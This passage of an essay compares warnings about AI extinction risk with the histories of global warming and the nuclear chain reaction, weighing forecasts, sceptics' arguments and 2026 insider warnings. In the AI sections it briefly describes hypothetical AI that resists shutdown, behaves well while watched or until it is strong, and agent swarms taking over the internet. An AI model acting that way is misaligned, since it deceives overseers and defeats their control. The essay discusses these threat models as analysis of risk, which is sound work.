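Nobody can calculate the chance of human extinction from past cases, so a stated probability is a degree of belief. Someone who says 10% thinks extinction is about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. Axios notes that inside an AI company such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. The figure is still meaningful, since someone this unsure has good reason to want precautions.

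Public estimates of AI risk often measure different things. Hinton's 10% to 20% is for human extinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as giving a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation, which includes harm that people or governments do with AI. AI Impacts' question had no deadline. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says estimates also depend heavily on each person's assumptions about future progress and how institutions will respond. Someone who thinks the danger is real may give a low number because they expect it to prompt governments to step in successfully.

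Experience will do little to show whose number was right. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and another puts it at 1%, and an observer thinks either is equally likely to be correct. After ten safe years, the probability that the gloomier forecaster was right has fallen only from 50% to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48%.

Researchers' estimates also depend on how questions are worded. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation, which is nearly the same question, the date was 2116. The median of 5% for extinction could easily be off by a similarly large factor, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a measurement. It is still good evidence for the rougher claim that most researchers think extinction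 is unlikely, but a great many are not willing to call the risk negligible.

### The case against the warning

LeCun's main argument is that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. People compete for power because they descend from social primates. A machine has no such ancestry, so it would have only the drives its designers gave it. He expects engineers to build in limits and improve them over time, just as decades of refinement made jet engines reliable.

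Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off without wanting to dominate, so the point about evolution doesn't answer his argument. The comparison with jet engines is a better reply, because it suggests that people will learn from small failures before they face large ones. They did so with aircraft because crashes are visible and leave other engineers alive to study them. The comparison fails if an AI has a reason to behave well until it is strong, as Bostrom feared, so much depends on whether problems appear in weak systems first. LeCun also thinks that language models will not lead to human-level AI. If he is right, people will have more time, but he expects other designs to get there.

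*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes an interview in which Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute (not Margaret Mitchell, the former Google researcher) said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. She doubts that such a machine makes sense, because one clever enough to outwit everyone would surely understand that the person who asked for paperclips did not want to die. She has been right about understanding, since language models are good at working out what people mean. Bostrom argued that a system can understand a value without acting on it, as a confidence trickster understands honesty. Whether training makes systems care about human values as well as understand them is an open question that philosophy alone won't settle, because it depends on how these systems learn.

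A week after the 2023 extinction statement, Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel, wrote in a letter titled *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023) that he could not see how AI would cause extinction. He promised to talk to people who thought it could. He cited the Stanford researcher Chris Manning, who thought a large, quiet majority of the field did not share the concern, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who had listed past panics over new technologies.

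Ng was right that the statement described no mechanism. The usual reply is that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. That is partly fair, but it assumes an opponent that is trying to win, and Ng wanted someone to show that AI would be one. If Manning's majority means people who think extinction unlikely, it exists, but it is smaller than he implied. Andreessen's list proves little because it contains only false alarms. Someone could make an equally long list of dangers that experts wrongly dismissed, such as leaded petrol.

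The most developed sceptical case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, and argue that it will do so at a similar pace.

1. Inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them are separate processes.
2. Adoption is slow, above all where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations, laws and habits have to change.
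3. So people will have time to notice failures and to keep control by ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

This argument is good for hospitals and banks but weaker for AI companies, which can use their own systems to speed up their research without waiting for anybody else to change. In June 2026 Anthropic said that AI might soon be able to design its successors with little human input. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports doubts about this. If scarce computing power or slow experiments delay this kind of research, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about how much time people will have. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about much the same thing in 2008.

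AI ethics researchers object mainly to the warning's effects. Emily Bender, a linguist, calls it a distraction from discrimination, surveillance, data theft and the exploitation of workers. Timnit Gebru sees it as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI. Swoboda and colleagues set out the reasoning in steps: talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates and turns lawmakers towards future systems, and so draws attention away from present harms. They reply that nobody has shown that the talk caused the investment. The success of ChatGPT explains both the talk and the investment. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but they are right that nobody has shown the causal link.

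The warning could distract people and still be true, though the distraction would be a reason to talk about it less. The complaint is strongest as a claim about priorities, which depends on how likely extinction is. A lawmaker who thinks the chance is one in a million should spend the time on surveillance, but one who accepts the median researcher's 5% could hardly call the subject a distraction.

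### The warnings of September 2026

By 2026, many of the most prominent warnings came from people who build AI systems. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the United States to support an international effort to develop the means to slow AI progress, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 signatories, including senior executives.

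Jacob Coxon went further in a post quoted in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Axios counted more than 110 million views of the post within days. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Coxon had worked at both companies on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September.

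Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling a superintelligence. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post reports in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

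On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. He feared that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed that the pace should slow (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Four days later 42 Fellows and Foreign Members of the Royal Society sent its president an open letter, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026). The letter shows the concern spreading beyond the companies to experts in a neighbouring field.

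### Outsiders who became insiders

Some of these insiders were worried before they had any standing in AI. Christiano wrote on LessWrong as a student and co-authored a paper on logic with Yudkowsky in 2013. He later led alignment work at OpenAI and helped develop a way to train models on human feedback. Hubinger worked at Yudkowsky's institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, before he joined Anthropic. Nanda has also long written on LessWrong.

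Amodei is a mixed case. He trained as a physicist and made his name building neural networks, but he was talking to people around the institute by 2011, and in 2016 he and Christiano helped write an influential paper on AI safety. It is unclear whether Coxon came from the forums. His job was to make the models more capable, unlike colleagues who were hired to work on their risks.

Hubinger and Christiano are clearly insiders, but they did not change their minds about AI risk as Bengio did. Counting them with Bengio and Hinton as converts would count the forums' opinion twice. Their testimony is still evidence, because they spent years working on real machines and continued to believe an argument that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made about imaginary ones. It would be stronger evidence if people who stopped believing the argument were equally likely to stay in safety research, but they probably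 aren't.

### Whether the warning serves the companies

Many people saw Hubinger's post as fear marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and warning that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. Some also suspect that leading companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. Brownell charges that a coordinated and well-funded campaign made the warning prominent.

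The warning predates the companies, so they did not invent it. Good published his in 1965, and Yudkowsky had become alarmed by 2003. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Sam Altman wrote in an essay in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that a machine might wipe people out while pursuing some unrelated goal. The earlier history of DeepMind and OpenAI suggests that the warning influenced the companies more than they influenced it.

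Brownell found that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had given money to both the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, the organisations behind the two open letters of 2023. It had also given $30 million to OpenAI and was paying the salaries of technology fellows in the US Senate. Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher, showed Brownell an email from the Future of Life Institute's president asking Brena to sign the extinction statement, with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Brena felt something was off and declined.

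The institute replied that it had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020, and Bengio said he was not affiliated with either organisation. Campaigners for true causes also raise money and use famous names, so none of this counts against the warning itself. But the money and famous names do make the number of signatures poor evidence of how many people reached the view independently. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, thought the money was probably influencing junior academics' choice of research.

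Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that, in UCL's survey, the share of researchers who named existential risk was about the same in companies and universities. Researchers in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much. This is some evidence that the concern is sincere, because if commercial interest were behind it, we would expect it to be more common in industry. The evidence is limited, since the findings date from 2024 and ordinary employees do not write their companies' publicity.

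The September speakers differed a good deal in what they stood to gain. Coxon gave up his job. Hubinger told potential investors that his employer had no plan for controlling its main product, which is unlikely to have been advertising. It is harder to tell what Amodei stood to gain from his essay. A real slowdown would cost Anthropic money, but calling for everyone to slow down together costs it very little if nobody expects that to happen, and Martin argues in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Some of those who play down the risk also have a stake in the industry. LeCun made many of his reassurances as chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andreessen invests in AI companies.

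Many Americans were worried before the September warnings. In a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Just after Coxon's resignation, Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. The polls worded the question differently, so they can't show how much the insiders changed opinion. Also, by 2025 Americans had been hearing about extinction from the heads of AI companies for more than two years.

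## Global warming

Most scientists once thought that carbon dioxide from burning coal could not warm the Earth. The first calculation that it would came in 1896, and in a 1979 report, a panel of leading climate scientists agreed on roughly how much. For much of the time between, the idea's main defender was a steam engineer who studied the climate as a hobby.

### Arrhenius and the ice ages

Sunlight passes easily through the air and warms the ground, which gives off heat as infrared radiation. Some gases absorb this radiation and send part of it back down, which keeps the surface warmer than it would otherwise be. The physicist John Tyndall showed in 1859 that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb infrared radiation.

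*CO2, the greenhouse effect and global warming* (Anderson, Hawkins and Jones, 2016) describes how Svante Arrhenius, a physicist in Stockholm, tried to work out whether changes in carbon dioxide could have caused the ice ages. He divided most of the globe into bands ten degrees of latitude wide. For each band and season, he calculated the temperature at which incoming and outgoing heat would balance at six different levels of carbon dioxide. He also allowed for warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. The arithmetic took him up to a year.

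Arrhenius (1896), in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature*, found that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 5 °C near the equator and 6 °C in the far north. He also noticed that multiplying the gas by a fixed factor always adds about the same number of degrees. In modern notation,

warming = *S* × log₂(*C*/*C*₀),

where *C*₀ is the old concentration, *C* is the new one and *S* is the warming from a doubling. If *S* is 5.5 °C, a 50% increase in the gas brings about 3.2 °C and a tripling about 8.7 °C, both close to the figures in his table. Climate scientists still compare their estimates by the value of *S*. His was too high, perhaps because the instrument behind his data could not measure the longer wavelengths accurately.

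Arrhenius got his information about coal from a colleague, the geologist Arvid Högbom, who had calculated that a year's coal burning released about a thousandth as much carbon dioxide as the air already contained. This was comparable to what natural processes added or removed. Arrhenius used the calculation in his 1896 paper as part of an argument that carbon dioxide levels could change enough to cause an ice age. He did not predict there that industry would warm the planet, but he considered the possibility in a lecture that year. He thought a doubling of carbon dioxide would take three thousand years and let our descendants "live under a warmer sky".

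By 1908, Svante Arrhenius expected industry to have a noticeable effect within a few centuries. In his popular book *Worlds in the Making* (1908), he lowered his estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to 4 °C and hoped for "more equable and better climates" and bigger harvests. Other scientists were equally optimistic. According to *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), a history published by the American Institute of Physics, Walther Nernst even imagined setting fire to useless coal seams to warm the climate.

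Arrhenius, the first insider to work out the warming effect, explained the mechanism but did not warn about it. He looked forward to the result, whereas Turing called the prospect of thinking machines a proper cause of anxiety.

He was also badly wrong about timing, although he had the figures to do better. If coal adds a thousandth of the original carbon dioxide every year and all of it stays in the air, the amount doubles in 1,000 years. But the coal figures in his own book, 510 million tons in 1890 and 890 million in 1904, imply that burning grew about 4% a year. At that growth rate, doubling would take only about 95 years. The sea takes up some of the gas, which makes both times longer, but growth in burning still makes the doubling time much shorter. Most of the scientists who followed him made the same mistake for the next half-century.

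### The saturation objection

In 1900 another Swedish physicist, Knut Ångström, published what looked like a refutation. His assistant, Herr Koch, had sent infrared radiation through a tube containing rather less carbon dioxide than a column of air reaching to the top of the atmosphere. When Koch removed a third of the gas, the absorption fell by no more than 0.4%. Carbon dioxide already seemed to be blocking nearly all the radiation it could, so adding more would make almost no difference. Water vapour also appeared to absorb the same wavelengths, and the air contains far more of it.

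Koch's measurement was somewhat off, since AIP reports that the absorption should have fallen by about 1%. The instruments of the time also blurred the details of the spectrum, so the two gases' absorption seemed to overlap completely when it doesn't. But the argument would have failed even with perfect measurements, because a tube of gas is a poor model of the atmosphere.

Air absorbs most of the infrared radiation that the ground gives off. It then gives off radiation of its own, which the air above absorbs in turn, up to a height where the air is thin enough for the radiation to escape into space. Adding carbon dioxide raises that height. The higher air is colder and so radiates less, which means the Earth loses less heat than it receives from the Sun. It warms until the two are equal again.

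Suppose the added gas raises the average height from which radiation escapes to space by 150 metres, and the air cools by 6.5 °C for every kilometre of height. The radiation then comes from air about 1 °C colder than before, and everything below has to warm by about 1 °C to restore the balance. This warming happens even if the air near the ground already absorbs all the radiation passing through it. Koch's tube could not have shown any of this, because the gas in it was all at much the same temperature and pressure.

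Arrhenius saw much of the answer. In a long paper, he attacked Koch's measurement and pointed out that the upper air matters most and holds very little water vapour. Other scientists seem not to have noticed the paper or not to have understood it. In 1931 the American physicist E. O. Hulburt calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 4 °C, but he worked at a naval laboratory and published in a journal that few meteorologists read. As late as 1951 the American Meteorological Society's standard reference work declared the theory abandoned because water vapour already absorbed the same radiation. *A Saturated Gassy Argument* (Weart and Pierrehumbert, 2007) rebuts the same objection, which people were still using against the case for global warming.

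The scientists who dropped Arrhenius's idea had a better excuse than the AI researchers who ignored Wiener and Good. An experiment seemed to prove the idea wrong, and the sea, which holds about fifty times as much carbon as the air, seemed certain to absorb any excess. Both arguments were reasonable, and it took specialised knowledge to see why they failed.

### Callendar's evidence

Guy Stewart Callendar, a successful steam engineer, revived the idea in 1938. Perkowitz (2021) recounts in *The unconventional scientist who predicted that rising carbon dioxide levels would change* that Callendar had learned physics in the laboratory of his father, a noted experimental physicist. Callendar knew a lot about heat, but he had no recognised work on the climate, and steam engineering is too far from meteorology to count as a neighbouring field. He was therefore an outsider, though less so by the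 end of his life, after he had written about three dozen more papers.

In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature*, Callendar (1938) estimated that people had added about 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air in the previous half-century, and that three-quarters of it had stayed there. He calculated that this increase should be warming the Earth by 0.003 °C a year. He then averaged the records of 147 weather stations by hand and found that the land had warmed about twice as fast. He concluded that carbon dioxide explained a large part of the warming, and that doubling its concentration would eventually warm the Earth by about 2 °C.

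Like Arrhenius, he welcomed the prospect. He thought that farmers would be able to grow crops further north and that "the return of the deadly glaciers should be delayed indefinitely".

The Royal Meteorological Society's journal printed Callendar's paper with the discussion that followed it. Sir George Simpson, a leading meteorologist, called the link between carbon dioxide and temperature "rather a coincidence" and added that a non-expert could not properly appreciate how the circulation of the atmosphere affects the absorption of radiation. *On increasing global temperatures* (Hawkins and Jones, 2013) reports that other speakers questioned the radiation physics and the accuracy of the carbon dioxide measurements. One participant asked for more about how carbon moves between air and sea. According to *The Sky is Rising!*, a commentary on the paper in a collection edited by David Archer and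 Raymond Pierrehumbert, Callendar answered that his notes on the subject were eight times as long as the rest of the paper and he had no room to publish them.

The meteorologists had some good arguments, though Simpson's remark about non-experts was not one of them. Old readings of carbon dioxide were unreliable because the level changed with the wind, and even a nearby flock of sheep could raise it. Callendar had also counted only the heat carried by radiation and left out the heat carried upwards by rising air. And a warmer world might have more clouds, which would reflect more sunlight and offset some of the warming. Callendar admitted that nobody could yet calculate this effect.

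Callendar's critics were probably right that most of the warming he had found was natural. *The Sky is Rising!* dates the first clear human influence to the 1970s. Hawkins and Jones suggest that he was slightly fortunate, since the extra natural warming made the trend easier to detect. His temperature record was excellent and closely matches a modern one built from far more stations. He also understood that saturation near the ground did not matter. He was right that carbon dioxide warms the Earth and that the Earth had warmed, but premature in thinking that the warming he had measured could prove the effect of carbon dioxide, so a careful meteorologist in 1938 could reasonably have remained unconvinced.

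### Better physics and the chemistry of the sea

The meteorologists' two main objections failed in the 1950s, after the American armed forces had begun paying for extensive research on the air and the oceans. Weapons engineers needed to know how infrared radiation travels through the atmosphere. The new measurements showed that at low pressure each broad absorption band separates into many thin lines, with gaps that let radiation through. The lines of carbon dioxide and water vapour mostly fall at different wavelengths.

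In 1952 the physicist Lewis Kaplan used a computer to show that more carbon dioxide in the upper air must change the balance of radiation. Gilbert Plass, who normally did calculations for weapons engineers, pursued the problem out of curiosity. By 1956 he had worked through the spectrum point by point and the atmosphere layer by layer, and concluded that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by 3–4 °C. AIP notes that he ignored changes in clouds and water vapour, so his figure convinced few people. But after his work, nobody could properly dismiss the effect by arguing that absorption was already saturated.

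The chemist Hans Suess found a way to trace carbon from fossil fuels. Living plants take in a little carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that decays over thousands of years, but coal and oil are so old that they have none left. If carbon from fuel was building up in the air, newer wood should contain proportionately less carbon-14. In 1955 Suess reported that it did, but the difference was only about 1%, and at first he took this to mean that the sea was absorbing most of the carbon dioxide from fuel.

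Suess then worked with Roger Revelle of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. They found that a typical molecule of carbon dioxide passes from the air into the sea within about ten years, which sounded reassuring. But Revelle realised that the chemistry of seawater pushes much of the gas back out. Dissolving carbon dioxide makes the water more acidic, and more acidic water holds less of it. The concentration in the air has to rise by about 10% for the surface water to hold about 1% more carbon. The deep sea could take far more, but the water takes centuries to circulate.

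Revelle did not immediately see how much this mattered. He assumed, as Arrhenius had, that industry would keep emitting carbon dioxide at a constant rate, so he expected the level in the air to rise by no more than 40%. The explanation was also so obscure that Callendar, after reading the paper, confessed he still did not understand why the oceans were taking up so little. In 1959 two meteorologists in Sweden, Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson, explained it clearly. They assumed instead that industry would keep growing, and calculated that carbon dioxide would rise by about 25% by 2000.

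### Keeling's measurements

Nobody had yet shown directly that the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere was rising. A Scandinavian group had tried with 15 stations, but readings varied between stations by as much as a factor of two, partly because of poor methods. A leading authority thought reliable estimates from such measurements "almost hopeless".

Charles David Keeling thought he could get rid of the noise in measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Revelle and Suess had some money to spare and hired him, and from 1958 he measured the gas in Antarctica and near the top of Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, far from factories and forests. His infrared instruments were about ten times as precise as earlier methods. Clair Patterson had to overcome a similar contamination problem to measure lead.

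Revelle had expected to take one careful reading of the world's carbon dioxide and have somebody repeat it a couple of decades later. But in 1960, with only two full years of Antarctic data, Keeling reported that the level had risen. The increase was about what would be expected if the sea was not absorbing most of the emissions. On Mauna Loa the level fell each summer as northern plants grew and rose again as they decayed, but every year it was higher than the year before.

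The eventual agreement among climate scientists rested on a measured quantity that anyone could check. A sceptic with a good enough instrument and a clean enough site could measure carbon dioxide without trusting Keeling's or Callendar's judgment, or accepting a theory of the climate. It also helped that the scientists who confirmed Callendar's idea relied on new evidence, even though they got the question partly from him, an outsider. Scientific American's *The Discovery of Global Warming*, an excerpt from a history of the subject, credits his claims with provoking a few scientists to look into the question in the 1950s.

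### From a rising gas to an agreed range

Keeling's curve proved that carbon dioxide was increasing, but it could not show how much warming would follow, and several leading scientists remained unworried after a decade of his data. In 1970 the veteran climate expert Helmut Landsberg thought the worst case was about 2 °C of warming over 400 years, which could "hardly be called cataclysmic". Hubert Lamb, one of the foremost experts on past climates, pointed out that the northern hemisphere had been cooling since the 1940s. According to Climate Lab Book (2013), the cooling probably occurred because particles from burning fuel reflected sunlight, masking the effect of the carbon dioxide emitted with them.

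Computer models included some of what Callendar and Plass had left out. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, at Princeton, published a model in which rising air carried heat upwards and warmer air held more moisture. When they doubled the carbon dioxide in the model, the surface warmed by a couple of degrees. Manabe's group and James Hansen's group at NASA later built models of the whole globe.

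In 1979 President Carter's Executive Office asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess the evidence. The meteorologist Jule Charney of MIT chaired a panel of nine, including Bolin, which met at Woods Hole in Massachusetts. Neither Manabe nor Hansen, whose work the panel assessed, was a member. The panel's report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979), put the most probable warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at "near 3°C with a probable error of 1.5°C", or a range of 1.5–4.5 °C.

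The top of that range is three times the bottom, so the panel had hardly settled the matter. Plass's estimate fell within it, as did Callendar's 2 °C and Arrhenius's 1908 figure of 4 °C. Scientists in 1979 had much better reasons than Arrhenius for believing a number of about this size, because they had tested each step separately and answered the objections about saturation and the sea.

When Charney's panel agreed that substantial warming was coming, the long pause in warming had only just ended, and the temperature record alone would not have persuaded a careful sceptic. The panel could agree before anyone could clearly detect the warming because its cause was measurable and the physics linking cause to effect was well understood.

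### The seven questions

1. **Who spoke first?** An amateur came before both Tyndall and Arrhenius. In 1856 the American painter Eunice Foote put a glass tube of carbon dioxide in the sun, found that it grew unusually hot, and suggested that an atmosphere with more of the gas would have made the Earth warmer. Scientists ignored her. But she was writing about the distant past, and it was the insiders Högbom and Arrhenius who brought in coal.

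2. **Was it a warning?** Not for sixty years. Plass wrote in the 1950s that climate change could be "a serious problem to future generations", and Revelle began telling journalists and officials that it deserved attention. Both were insiders by any reasonable standard, so the first real warnings came from within science.

3. **Who carried it?** Callendar did, almost alone, from 1938 until the mid-1950s. He was defending a factual claim, however, and never became a campaigner against the danger.

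4. **How did the field answer?** At first with an experiment and then mostly with neglect. Callendar got a hearing in a leading journal, and textbooks routinely mentioned him, if only briefly.

5. **What moved the field?** Measurements did, above all of infrared absorption, carbon-14 and the air on Mauna Loa. Military money paid for much of the work, but the armed forces wanted it for other purposes and had no stake in whether the planet was warming.

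6. **What interests did the warners have?** Hardly any that would explain a false alarm. Callendar made his living from steam, which people mostly raised by burning fuel, and Plass was taking time off from his normal work. Revelle could hope for more research funds, but a rising curve that others could check left little room for exaggeration.

7. **How did it turn out?** Events vindicated the warning. In 1972 the British meteorologist J. S. Sawyer predicted a rise of 0.6 °C by 2000, and he was right. AIP dates the announcement that scientists had unequivocally detected global warming to 2001, close to when Plass and Revelle had said it would become visible. Governments have been much slower. Anderson and colleagues note that 195 countries agreed in Paris in 2015 to aim to keep warming well below 2 °C, nearly sixty years after Revelle and Suess published their work on the sea.

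## The nuclear chain reaction

People feared atomic weapons before anyone knew how to release the energy in atoms, whereas climate scientists knew how carbon dioxide could warm the Earth decades before any of them thought it dangerous.

In 1903 the physicist Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy explained radioactivity as the change of one element into another, which gives off a great deal of energy. Soddy wrote a popular book on the subject, *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909). Scientific American's May 1914 review, *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time*, traced the atomic bombs in Wells's new novel, *The World Set Free*, to Soddy's book. In the novel, scientists learn to make matter radioactive at will in 1933, and atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war in 1956. Soddy publicly warned of atomic war in 1915.

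### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Rutherford discussed the novel with a New Zealand newspaper in August 1914. According to the Herald's *RADIO ACTIVITY*, he considered atomic bombs a dream of the future, because nobody had found a way to change how fast radioactive substances release energy, even with extreme heat or cold.

By 1933 physicists could split some atoms by firing protons at them. On 11 September Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who hoped to get power this way was "talking moonshine". *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces the report in *The Times*, which gives his reason. A proton that hits a nucleus may release far more energy than it carried, but very few protons hit one. If a hit returned 50 times the proton's energy and one proton in a million hit, the experimenter would get back only a 20,000th of the energy used.

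Shorter news reports left this reasoning out. The Evening Star's *MARSH OF SCIENCE* (1933), a printed cable, said only that experiments had proved the hope of atomic energy to be moonshine. But Rutherford also went further than his reasoning supported. In another statement, he said people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value. He was right about protons, but his long-term prediction was wrong. Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction nine years later.

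The historian John Jenkin thinks Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy to delay a terrible weapon, which would mean his famous denial was not his real opinion. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says he feared people might release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. But his argument about protons was sound enough to explain the speech without a hidden motive.

The story is a good reason not to treat an eminent scientist's "never" as final, in AI or any other field, but it doesn't justify expecting such denials to be wrong. Physicists have also correctly dismissed many ideas, and few people remember those.

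### Szilard's idea

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, was in London when he read about Rutherford's speech. He had read Wells the year before. He had never worked in nuclear physics, so in 1933 he was a neighbouring expert. Szilard recalls in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he thought of a way round the problem while crossing Southampton Row. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction could sustain itself without a beam.

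Suppose each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones that split further nuclei. After *n* rounds, one neutron has become *kⁿ*. If *k* is 2, 80 rounds produce about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. Some neutrons escape through the surface of the material, and a bigger lump loses a smaller share of them. The smallest amount that can sustain the reaction is called the critical mass.

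Good's intelligence explosion depends on a similar number, the ratio of the gains from one round of improvement to the gains from the round before. This ratio is harder to measure than the one in a nuclear chain reaction, which physicists could determine by counting neutrons.

In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he later assigned it to the British Admiralty because that was the only way to keep it secret. He did not know which element would work. His first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He asked the chemist Chaim Weizmann for £2,000 to test all the elements in turn, but Weizmann could not raise the money. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions Szilard had in mind. His experiments at a London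 hospital in the summer of 1934 won him recognition as a nuclear physicist, so he was an insider well before the crucial discovery.

On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, because he could not make the process work. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium, a result that Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained as fission. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his letter.

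### Ten per cent

Szilard realised that splitting uranium would probably release neutrons, and he wanted physicists to keep any such result from Germany. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University in New York, to pass this on to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, meaning about 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it, and that he would get excited if a doctor told him he had a 10% chance of dying of pneumonia.

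Some twenty years later, Szilard recalled that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. The account relies on Szilard's memory, but the disagreement fits what both men did that spring.

Suppose a precaution would do harm *C* and would prevent a loss *L* if the danger is real, which has probability *p*. The precaution is worth taking when *pL* is greater than *C*. If *p* is 10%, the loss must be more than ten times the harm. So Fermi could have been right that a chain reaction was unlikely and still wrong to do nothing about it. His better objection was that secrecy would damage science. Szilard's reasoning was good, but the later success of the bomb doesn't prove that, because the calculation would have been the same if uranium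 had turned out to release no neutrons.

In his 2023 essay, Bengio used this episode to distinguish caution in scientific inquiry from caution in decisions, a point he credits to Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance. A scientist should not announce a danger as fact on weak evidence, but a government may have to prepare for it on the same evidence. This is a fair argument against treating the median AI researcher's 5% chance of extinction as a reason to relax, but it does not establish which precautions would work or what they would cost.

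People worried about AI are fond of the story. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells it. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, had earlier published a 72-page study by Katja Grace, partly to check whether Szilard really had foreseen the weapon and reduced the risk (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). It is natural for people worried about AI to choose a case in which the worried man was right.

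### An afternoon's experiment

Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor to rent a gram of radium, and had a block of beryllium sent from England. Radium makes beryllium give off slow neutrons. He and Walter Zinn aimed the slow neutrons at uranium and looked for fast neutrons, which could only come from fission. They found them on 3 March 1939, after one afternoon's work at Columbia. Fermi borrowed the neutron source and confirmed the result with a different experiment.

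The group estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. The true number is about 2.5. Until 2 December 1942, it was still uncertain whether a real reactor would lose too many neutrons to sustain the reaction. Herbert Anderson, who worked on these experiments, credits Fermi in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* with building what Szilard had invented eight years earlier.

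AI researchers have no comparable experiment. The physicists could test the doubtful step with a piece of uranium far too small to explode, and the same physics applied to a large one. A test of a weak AI system may reveal little about a much stronger one, especially if the stronger one has a reason to behave well while people are watching. Bengio adds that nobody has experience with machines more capable than people to help judge what is safe, and that waiting for irreversible damage would be too late. An experiment brought Fermi and Szilard closer to agreement after about six weeks, while the disagreement over AI has lasted for decades.

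### The attempt at secrecy

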